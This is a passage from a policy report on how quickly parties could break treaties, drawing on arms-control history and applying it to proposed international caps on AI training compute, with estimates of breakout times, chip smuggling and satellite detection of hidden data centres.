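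*d* + *r* < *N* + *B*

where *d* and *r* are again the time to decide and the time for the response to take effect, and *B* is the breakout time. If the party starts work in secret on the day it gives notice, the others have only *B*. Lawful preparation during the notice period also shortens *B*.

| Treaty | Notice | Who left | First major step the treaty had forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Japan, December 1934 | Battleship *Yamato* in service after 7 years |
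| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | United States, December 2001 | First new interceptor in its silo after 2 years and 7 months |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 6 months | United States, February 2019 | First missile test after 6½ months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | North Korea, January 2003 | First nuclear test after 3 years and 9 months |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | Nobody (expired in February 2026) | – |

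The naval treaty, which limited the battleships of five powers, gave the other parties enough time to respond. Battleships took about four years to build, and everyone was free to start when the treaty ended on 31 December 1936. Britain began the *King George V* the next day. Both Britain and the United States had new battleships in service before the *Yamato*, although Japan hid how large the *Yamato* was.

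Six months' notice was also enough for Russia when the United States left the treaty on missile defences. Russia already had far more missiles than the planned American interceptors could stop. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared itself free of START II, an agreement that would have made it give up its land-based missiles with multiple warheads. It could respond that quickly because it only had to keep weapons it already had.

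The INF Treaty had the same notice period, but the notice gave much less protection. Sixteen days after its withdrawal took effect, the United States tested a missile of a type the treaty had banned, a version of a cruise missile it already had at sea. Russia did not need the notice period to prepare, because its own banned missile was already in service.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. This is too short for a state that already has plutonium or highly enriched uranium, because converting that material into weapon components takes three months at most. North Korea did not give the full notice. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993 but suspended it a day before it was due to take effect, and in January 2003 it claimed that only one day of the original notice remained. The IAEA referred the matter to the Security Council the next month, but the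 council passed no resolution on North Korea until 2006. The notice would have had to last several years to cover that delay.

New START's notice period was also three months, but in February 2023 Russia "suspended" the treaty with immediate effect, a step the text did not provide for, while promising to respect its numerical limits. Three months would have been too short for either side to expand its forces fully. Hafemeister, in *Summing Up*, estimated in the 1990s that the United States would need from months to a few years to adapt its missiles and bombers to carry its reserve warheads. Russia faced similar work, so it would have gained little from a sudden exit before the United States could begin to match it.

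### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to settle in advance how the UN Security Council would respond to a violation. UN sanctions normally need a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. The negotiators therefore agreed on a procedure in which a veto could not block the sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, any party to the deal could notify the council that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments. The old sanctions would then return automatically after 30 days unless the council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto.

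Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed. Russia and China proposed a six-month extension a week later, and it failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, three weeks before the procedure would have expired.

The procedure's time limit worked as intended, but it applied only to the last part of the decision. Iran had begun to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, six years before the three governments started the procedure, which they had held back as a threat while they negotiated. An American attempt to use it in 2020 failed because most council members held that the United States had lost the right when it left the deal.

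Thirty days had also become too long, because Iran's breakout time had fallen from about a year under the deal to less than a week by early 2025. Sanctions take months or years to hurt, and Russia and China refused to recognise their return. Iran responded to the sanctions by declaring its new inspection agreement void, so the penalty made further violations harder for the other parties to detect.

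### Launch notifications

Some notices are meant to prevent false alarms. A missile test can look like the start of a nuclear attack, and a missile can fly between the United States and Russia in about half an hour. That leaves no time for an inspection or a meeting, so the country running the test has to notify the other before the launch.

Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range missile from land or a submarine. Each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and where the warheads should come down. It goes through dedicated centres in Washington and Moscow and stays valid for four days. A party that wants to end the agreement must give 12 months' notice, four times as long as under New START. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) found no reported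 disruption since the agreement took effect. Russia said it kept sending notices after it suspended New START, and neither side has accused the other of stopping since that treaty expired.

A launch notice helps only if it reaches the radar crews. In January 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews.

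After this scare, the United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to open a joint centre in Moscow, where officers from both countries would share early-warning data around the clock. Disputes over missile defence, funding and legal liability kept it from opening. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest agreements between two countries last, while broad and intrusive ones tend to fail.

Modest agreements also have gaps. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give each other 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, but not of cruise missile tests. When India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, it did not use its hotlines to explain, and acknowledged the accident only two days later. China has no agreement with the United States to give notice of missile tests, though it notified Washington before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in 2024.

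A state could also abuse a notice by announcing a test and launching an attack instead. This worry is more serious under the agreement between India and Pakistan, which allows several launches within one five-day window. Radar crews therefore still have to check that each missile heads for the announced area.

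## How much time a limit on AI training leaves

The breakout time from a limit on AI training depends on the size of the run, the number of chips the violator has and the quality of its training methods.

### Proposed limits

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to prevent the early development of superintelligence, or AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with these rules:

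| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training run | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs advance approval and monitoring |
| Training run | Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Post-training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Connected group of chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared data centre |

Post-training is further training of a finished model, for example to make it better at reasoning or at a particular task. The limit on post-training is lower because 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot recall these models, but they might stop people from improving them much.

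Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They would instead ban training runs that use more than a set amount of compute, slightly below what DeepSeek-V3 used. That Chinese model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and was near the state of the art in August 2025. The low limit leaves a margin for better algorithms, which make models more capable for the same compute. A ban at 10²⁶ FLOP would disrupt the industry less at first, but developers are quickly passing that level. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above it by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

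Versions of the MIRI draft differ on how a training run is approved. In the version by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both agree in writing before a monitored run starts. In the treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website, a run may go ahead if the agency has not responded within 30 days, though the agency can extend this period. Automatic approval is risky because an understaffed agency could miss the deadline and let a dangerous run start.

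### How long a run takes

At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40 per cent use, the length of a run in seconds is

FLOP / (chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4)

| H100-equivalents | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

The bottom row is realistic for a large company or state. Leading AI supercomputers already had more than 100,000 chips in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

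The real times could be shorter. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, whereas the formula gives 18 days. Their estimate implies that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice. An H100 can reach that speed by using less precise numbers, which it processes about twice as fast, and every time in the table would then fall by 60 per cent. The real times could also be longer, because the formula assumes that the work divides evenly among the chips and that nothing breaks down, and it leaves out the smaller experiments that developers run first.

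Under a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a state with 10,000 chips ready could finish a forbidden run in three days, less than the 7–10 days the IAEA estimates for turning plutonium metal into bomb parts. Even if another government noticed the run on the first day, it could hardly confirm it, tell its partners and agree on a response by the third. Warning of a hidden run therefore has to come earlier, while the violator is still gathering chips.

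The limit of 16 H100-equivalents allows this because it makes gathering the chips a violation, whatever they are for. The 1946 plan followed the same logic and would have made any uranium mine in national hands a danger signal. Under the limit, breakout time runs from the first hidden chips to the end of the training run. Suppose a state needs four months to collect and install 10,000 chips. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, that would be nearly all of its breakout time. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the total would be about 13 months, and the chips would be computing for more than nine of them, so signals from the working data centre, such as its power use, could still come in time.

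A smaller violator would need fewer chips. About 1,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, so 1,000 would cost about $31 million, which many companies could afford, as could states.

A state could cross the limit without gaining an advantage, since a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would have been unremarkable in 2025. If a decisive model took 10²⁸ FLOP, a number chosen only for illustration, training it would take almost 80 years with 10,000 chips, almost eight years with 100,000, and 290 days with a million. The low limit therefore forces a state with serious ambitions to hide far more chips than the rules allow, and for longer. How much time this margin provides is unknown, because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be.

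### Leaving openly

A government could also expel the inspectors and start a banned run on 100,000 declared chips that it already owns legally. The other parties would know at once, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take only 29 days. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI. They note that if the parties instead scrapped their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. As a compromise, they propose concentrating the chips in fewer places, where other states can watch them more easily and disable them if necessary.

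A withdrawal notice would add some time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months, so that members can leave before a country outside the agreement finishes building a data centre for chips it has already acquired, if it has enough of them for a training run at the limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

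A short notice period lets members respond to an outsider but gives them less warning when one of their own leaves. If a member with 100,000 chips obeyed the rules until its notice ended, it could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP about five months after announcing its withdrawal. The others would have to decide and act within that time. The construction figure is for very large sites, and a data centre for 1,000 chips would probably take less time to build. Under a low limit, even a four-month exit could therefore be too slow to respond to an outsider.

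### Better algorithms and post-training

Better algorithms steadily weaken a fixed limit on FLOP. Finke therefore expects a cap to slow AI progress but not to stop it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability have fallen to a third each year. If that continued, a run equivalent to one of 10²⁶ FLOP today would shrink as follows:

| Years from now | FLOP needed | Time on 10,000 chips |
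|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 290 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 96 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 11 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.2 days |

After a little over four years, a training run under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP could match what a run of 10²⁶ FLOP achieves today. The smallest group of chips that inspectors need to find would shrink at the same rate. Sixteen chips today would correspond to a single chip after two and a half years, and later to ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could or should monitor.

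Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A similar discovery would reduce the 290 days in the table to about 40. If the discoverers kept it secret, other governments would still be planning for the longer breakout time.

The MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. Monitored runs could use only approved techniques, and officials would test the resulting models to see how far algorithms had advanced. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could lower the FLOP limits immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, any member of the Executive Council could veto the change, including a member that wanted to use the new technique that prompted it. Research is much harder to observe than a data centre, so algorithms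 would probably keep improving and the limits would still need regular cuts.

Post-training also shortens breakout, because the violator starts from a finished model. Similarly, a state that starts from uranium enriched to 60 per cent has already done most of the enrichment work. A post-training run at the limit of 10²³ FLOP takes seven hours on 10,000 chips. Even 16 chips, which the draft lets anyone keep outside declared data centres, would reach that limit in about six months, or in ten weeks at the faster rate that Scher and colleagues assume.

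Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, as OpenAI has done starting with its o-series models. A limit on training does not count the operations used this way. Scher and colleagues warn that a major advance in this method could endanger the agreement with little notice.

### Gan's model of a pause

The run-time formula gives how long a known amount of computation takes. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long a country behind in AI would need to overtake a rival that has stopped. Gan's model links this time to the amount of monitoring two countries would be willing to pay for.

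In the main example, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. Both keep adding chips, doubling their computing capacity every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power a country puts into research only doubles its speed, so the speed of research at a given level of ability doubles every year.

Now suppose the follower secretly resumes work while the leader stands still. It makes progress through its own research, at speed *a*, and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G* at the start and the speeds stay constant, the catch-up time is

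(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to learn from the leader and has to do the last part of the work itself. Catching up therefore takes longer than the original six months. Gan assumes it takes 12 months, a figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and adjusts the model's other numbers to match. Diffusion then closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and initially provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

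During the pause, the gap between leader and follower stays the same but chips accumulate, so a secret effort goes faster if it begins later. In the full model, the time needed to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.74 after two. A monitoring system that needs ten months to detect a violation would be fast enough if the violation began on the first day of the pause, but if it began a year later, the follower would overtake the leader before the system detected it.

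To find how much monitoring would deter the follower, Gan uses the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, with *T* = 3.2, *C* = 2.5, *P* = 1.0 and *S* = 0.6. The follower complies if its chance of being stopped is at least (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *P*), which is 32 per cent here. The same formula applies to any violation that nobody can reverse once it succeeds.

Monitoring produces findings at random times, at an average rate of *m* a month if a country is cheating. The chance of at least one finding within a response window of *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). Setting this equal to 32 per cent gives the lowest rate that deters:

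*m* = ln[(*T* − *P*)/(*C* − *P*)] / *w* = 0.383/*w*

The 0.383 measures the temptation to cheat. The window is the catch-up time minus the leader's restart time, and Gan sets the restart time to zero in the main example. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so the required rate is 0.383/12, or 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, a violation would go undetected for 31 months on average. Monitoring this slow still deters cheating because a 32 per cent chance that cheating fails is enough to make the follower prefer compliance.

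Finally, each country will pay for monitoring only if it still does better than in an open race. Cooperation is worth 2.5 and a race 1.0, so neither country will spend more than 1.5. Monitoring costs 27 times the rate *m*, which limits the rate to 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, detection takes 18 months on average, and monitoring deters violations only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

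| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Average detection time needed to deter (months) | Would both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | No |

Catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. Until then, cooperation is what Gan calls supportable, meaning both countries can do at least as well by joining and complying as by racing. They may still race, because racing is also a stable outcome. If each country expects the other to race, neither gains by holding back.

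### What changes the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
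| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

In this model, a slow response shortens the agreement. If the leader takes two months to restart, the agreement lasts eight months less. Matched safety research makes the pause safer, which makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting.

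Near-equal rivals have less time. A follower that is still six months behind but has the leader's computing power catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, because it relies on its own research and does not slow down near the end. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring at the original cost, but both would at half the cost. If the two countries start level, a country that cheats moves ahead immediately. An agreement can then work only if a small lead is harmless and the violator needs many months to build a decisive one.

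Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, close to the six months in Gan's example. But the response window also depends on how much computing power China has and how much it learns from American work, so a similar lead does not guarantee a similar window. Trying to keep algorithms secret could lengthen the window. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15.

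### How far to trust the dates

Gan presents the payoffs as illustrations and writes that no evidence guides the values behind them. In these payoffs, strategic control over AI is worth four times as much to a country as survival without it. If it were worth six times as much, the same formulas would require a response window of 8.6 months instead of 6.9, and cooperation would end at about month 12. Doubling the monitoring cost, which also has no evidence behind it, would rule out the agreement.

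The model's standard is also weak for a party that fears disaster. At the lowest detection rate that deters, a secret effort would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even with the most monitoring the countries would buy, it would succeed 51 per cent of the time at the start of the pause. Reducing this to 5 per cent would take a finding every four months on average, about four and a half times the rate they are willing to pay for. The agreement in the example therefore relies on deterrence and offers little timely warning.

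In the model, every finding is true and everyone believes it. Real monitoring also produces false alarms, and checking each finding would use part of the response window, just as a slow restart does.

Another assumption is that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader. But the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed. If all that mattered were being first to build such AI, the follower would gain nothing from this violation. The 12-month window matters only if the follower could use its brief lead, for example to attack the leader's computers or coerce its government.

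Whether the threat to restart is credible also depends on the risk of catastrophe. The payoffs are based on a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race and 10 per cent under cooperation, but Gan's own simulation of the scenario gives 80 per cent for a race and 2.3 per cent for a completed pause. With those figures, a leader that caught the follower cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join the race. The follower would know this, so the threat would not be credible.

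The threat to respond to cheating by joining a race becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less deadly. Cooperation is then supportable until month 10.4. A milder scenario does not help. If a race carries only a 28 per cent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that they stop paying for monitoring almost at once. In the more dangerous scenario, an agreement would need some other response to cheating for its first six months, such as disabling the violator's chips.

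The direction of Gan's main result is more reliable than its dates. If countries keep adding chips during a pause and could secretly use them for research, a violation that begins later will take less time to succeed. Negotiators could counter this by limiting the number of chips as well as their use, or by requiring faster detection each year.

### Plan A and slow hidden projects

In Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation to governments, the AI Futures Project takes a more hopeful view of hidden work. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, as wanting AI development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

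In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides audit. Companies keep training better models there, under a ceiling on ability that the two governments raise together. They also open their research to each other. They pause in 2035, with models at about the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

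Plan A has no fixed FLOP limit like the one in the MIRI draft. It relies instead on hidden projects being too slow to matter. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, reports the group's estimate that 98.5 per cent of existing chips could be traced. A project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, likewise write that a project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects.

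The hidden project is slow because developing much better AI takes many experiments and training runs, and the open projects have hundreds of times as many chips. A single run could be quick, so the estimate does not depend on its length. In one version of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in six days and pass the MIRI limit in under an hour and a half. Because a hidden project can copy algorithms but not data centres, Plan A also tries to get most of its progress from more chips instead of better algorithms.

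Gan's 12 months and Plan A's decade are estimates for different violations. In Gan's scenario, the follower secretly runs its entire research programme, which would be very hard to hide if inspectors were in its main data centres. If the follower uses only 1.5 per cent of its computing power, Gan's equations give roughly two to three years to catch up with a rival that has stopped advancing. That is still much less than a decade, but Plan A estimates the time to a decisive advantage, which would require going far beyond catching up.

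Whether the hidden project could keep pace with the open ones also matters less once they stop. It would probably fall further behind until 2035, but it could only gain on them during the five-year pause. Five years is much longer than the 18.9 or even 31.8 months for which cooperation is supportable in Gan's examples. Those figures do not apply directly to Plan A, because Gan freezes AI at an earlier stage, when it can do the work of a machine-learning engineer but not of the best scientists. Plan A also expects monitoring to improve so much by 2040 that no hidden project could survive undetected. In Gan's terms, it expects the cost of detection to fall faster than the response window shrinks.

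Better algorithms could shorten the decade more than anything else. If the computation needed fell to a third each year, a hidden project with a fixed number of chips could do in its fifth year what would have taken 81 times as many chips in its first. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that once a university's computers could train a dangerous model, an agreement between countries that do not trust each other would become impossible. Making all research public makes this worse in one respect, because a hidden project can read about every advance.

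A country's open withdrawal also becomes more dangerous as chips are added. A government that abandoned Plan A in 2035 would have far more computing power on its territory than in 2029, and it could use that power with help from models nearly as capable as the best human researchers. Hidden projects might still be years from a decisive advantage, but this government could start its first banned training run as soon as it expelled the auditors.

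## Signals of hidden AI chips and data centres

A hidden training run can finish within days, so a useful warning has to come from the preparations. A government that wants an undeclared data centre needs chips, a building, power and cooling equipment, and people who know how to train a model. Outsiders might notice any of these. The table lists the signals in roughly the order a project starting from nothing would produce them, although people can reveal the project at any stage.

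| Signal | When it appears | How often outsiders can look | Must the other state cooperate? | What looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and diversion | 3–12 months or more before training | At each sale or audit | Partly, because sellers hold the records | Lawful resale, stock in warehouses, accounting errors |
| Construction | 4–30 months before | Every few days by satellite, in clear weather | No | Warehouses, factories |
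| Power and cooling equipment | Last few months before | Every few days by satellite, in clear weather | No for satellites, yes for aircraft | Other data centres, cryptocurrency mines, large hospitals |
| Heat and electricity use | During final tests and the run itself | Continuously from meters, or when a thermal satellite passes | Yes for meters, no for satellites | Smelters, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
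| Staff movements | Months or years before | Irregularly, or at agreed interviews | Yes for interviews, no for spying | Ordinary job changes, lawful secret work |
| Whistleblowers | Any time after recruitment | Nobody can schedule it | No, but they need a safe way to report | Rumours, grudges, planted stories |

The lead times are rough estimates for a new site. If a government already had hidden chips and a finished building when the agreement began, the first three signals would have passed before anyone had a reason to look for them.

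### Missing chips

Epoch AI, a research group, assumes in the *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres that a chip is first used about three months after it is sold. The sale is therefore an early signal, and for new chips it is also easy to follow. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, a hidden project could use only chips made before the tracking began.

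Finding those older chips is much harder. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) names three kinds that governments would struggle to find: smuggled chips with no paper trail, stockpiles that a state builds up because it expects a ban, and chips in military data centres that a state will not open to inspectors. The last kind is a problem even if nobody is cheating, because a government with no undeclared chips on its bases would have to prove this to a rival without letting the rival in.

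Sales records can link most chips to an owner, though they don't show where the chips are now. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 per cent, belong to a known company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million have Chinese owners and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

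Smuggling into China is the best evidence of how well governments track chips today. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's.

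Epoch AI reached this figure by blending two estimates. The first starts from court cases and press reports, which allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted these allegations, since many are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China, and then scaled up the result to allow for undiscovered cases. This gave a median of 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in banned chips in China by the likely sales of each, which gives 700,000.

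The weak point is the scaling from detected cases to the total. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25 per cent of all diversion, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. It based this partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. A detection rate of 10 per cent would mean eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 per cent.

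Investigators also tend to find smuggling late. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone. The US Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the indictment made the allegations public. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat smuggler often reveals earlier shipments, so investigators eventually find more smuggling than they could have stopped.

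An agreement might do better than export controls, because both governments would have promised to stop the trade, whereas selling these chips inside China is currently legal. It might also do worse if one of the governments organised the smuggling itself. The AI Futures Project considers that case in the supplement on covert projects to its Plan A scenario. It estimates that a competent Chinese diversion effort that starts a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80 per cent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that American officials carry out Plan A's tracking policies competently.

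In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so these percentages amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million, with a median of about 1.5 million. Even 200,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips already make up 3 per cent of world capacity, more than twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The two are compatible because Plan A assumes much closer tracking than exists now and a hunt for chips that have already gone missing. But the AI Futures Project's lower figure depends heavily on that hunt succeeding. The word "unambiguous" also matters, because the United States might have enough inconclusive evidence to request a challenge inspection long before it had proof.

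### What satellites see, and when

A large new data centre gives off signals long before it can train anything. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the imagery analyst Christina Krawec, puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months. Across the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt (GW) of capacity, about the electricity use of a million American homes, ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Smaller sites can take less time, and the shortest so far for a leading data centre is about four months.

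Data centre builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and walls, and only then install most of the cooling equipment and electrical substations. Krawec tracked these stages at a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A satellite image from 3 May 2024 showed fenced construction yards more than five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken that month showed unfinished foundations. The company first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

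The images were a better guide to progress than the announcements, but the yards they showed in May 2024 could have been for almost any large building. Epoch AI distinguishes data centres from warehouses and factories by three features: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. Most of these are installed late in construction, so satellites may show building work a year or two before a site opens, but not that it is a data centre until a few months before. For a site that takes 24 months to build, the detection delay could easily be 18 months.

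Once the cooling equipment is in place, analysts can estimate how much computing it serves. They count and measure the units and fans, then calculate how much heat the equipment could remove. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit. Dividing the power by the amount used per chip, including the chip's share of the server, gives an estimate of the number of chips. Analysts can still misidentify the equipment, as Epoch AI did when it first mistook the cooling units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for a different type and calculated an implausible 1.5 GW for one building.

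Photographs of equipment have already exposed one breach of the rules. In spring 2025 an aircraft photographed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, where, according to Krawec, the company had permission for 15. After public complaints xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and an image from October showed 12. The flight was possible because the site was well known and the airspace above it was open. A rival state could easily close its airspace, which would leave satellites as the main way to photograph its sites without permission.

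Epoch AI, a small group that uses commercial images and public records to locate data centres, estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. When the database opened in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the total.

Epoch AI's data do not show how much of a hidden stock of AI chips outsiders would find. A government that searched for everything should find more than Epoch AI, which concentrates on big, recent sites and says that it is missing many data centres below 100 MW. But Epoch AI hears of most sites from news reports, company announcements or permits before studying them by satellite, and a hidden project would be harder to find because it would issue no announcements.

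### The 10-megawatt limit

Data centres become much harder to detect below about 10 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, because their cooling equipment starts to resemble that of other buildings. Ten megawatts is roughly what 10,000 H100-equivalents need. Larger sites are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them.

| Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling | What else has it |
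|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

This is partly because cooling towers of the kind used at large data centres pay off only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and very few buildings that small have cooling towers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 per cent of smaller buildings.

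The other evidence is a small test by Joshua Clymer, who wrote a classifier, a program to tell data centres from other buildings. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four misses are too few to establish the size below which it fails, since a classifier that could recognise half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test cannot show where in that range recognition begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

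The test was also a better measure of recognising a data centre than of finding one. Krawec doubts that analysts could pick out even very large data centres without knowing roughly where to look, because the buildings can be too generic. She considers satellite images much better for following construction at a known site. Even the huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk went unnoticed for a year or more. A classifier could search a whole country faster than people can, but it would also flag ordinary buildings, which somebody would have to check.

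Some large data centres lack the usual visible features even though nobody is hiding them. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external cooling fans and can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. Smaller data centres can occupy existing commercial buildings, so there may be no new construction to see.

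If a government does try to hide its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders could not fully rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They have studied this case less than the others and are very uncertain about it.

This leaves a large gap below the 10 MW limit. The MIRI draft allows only 16 H100-equivalents outside declared data centres, but satellites can reliably identify only groups of chips several hundred times larger than that. A site with 1,000 chips would probably escape notice from space and could complete a banned run in a month. The gap matters less if only much larger runs are dangerous.

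The gap will also grow. Satellite images show cooling equipment, which depends on a site's power use rather than its computing capacity. As chips do more work per watt, a 10 MW site will hold more H100-equivalents, and better algorithms will reduce the number that a violator needs.

### Heat and electricity

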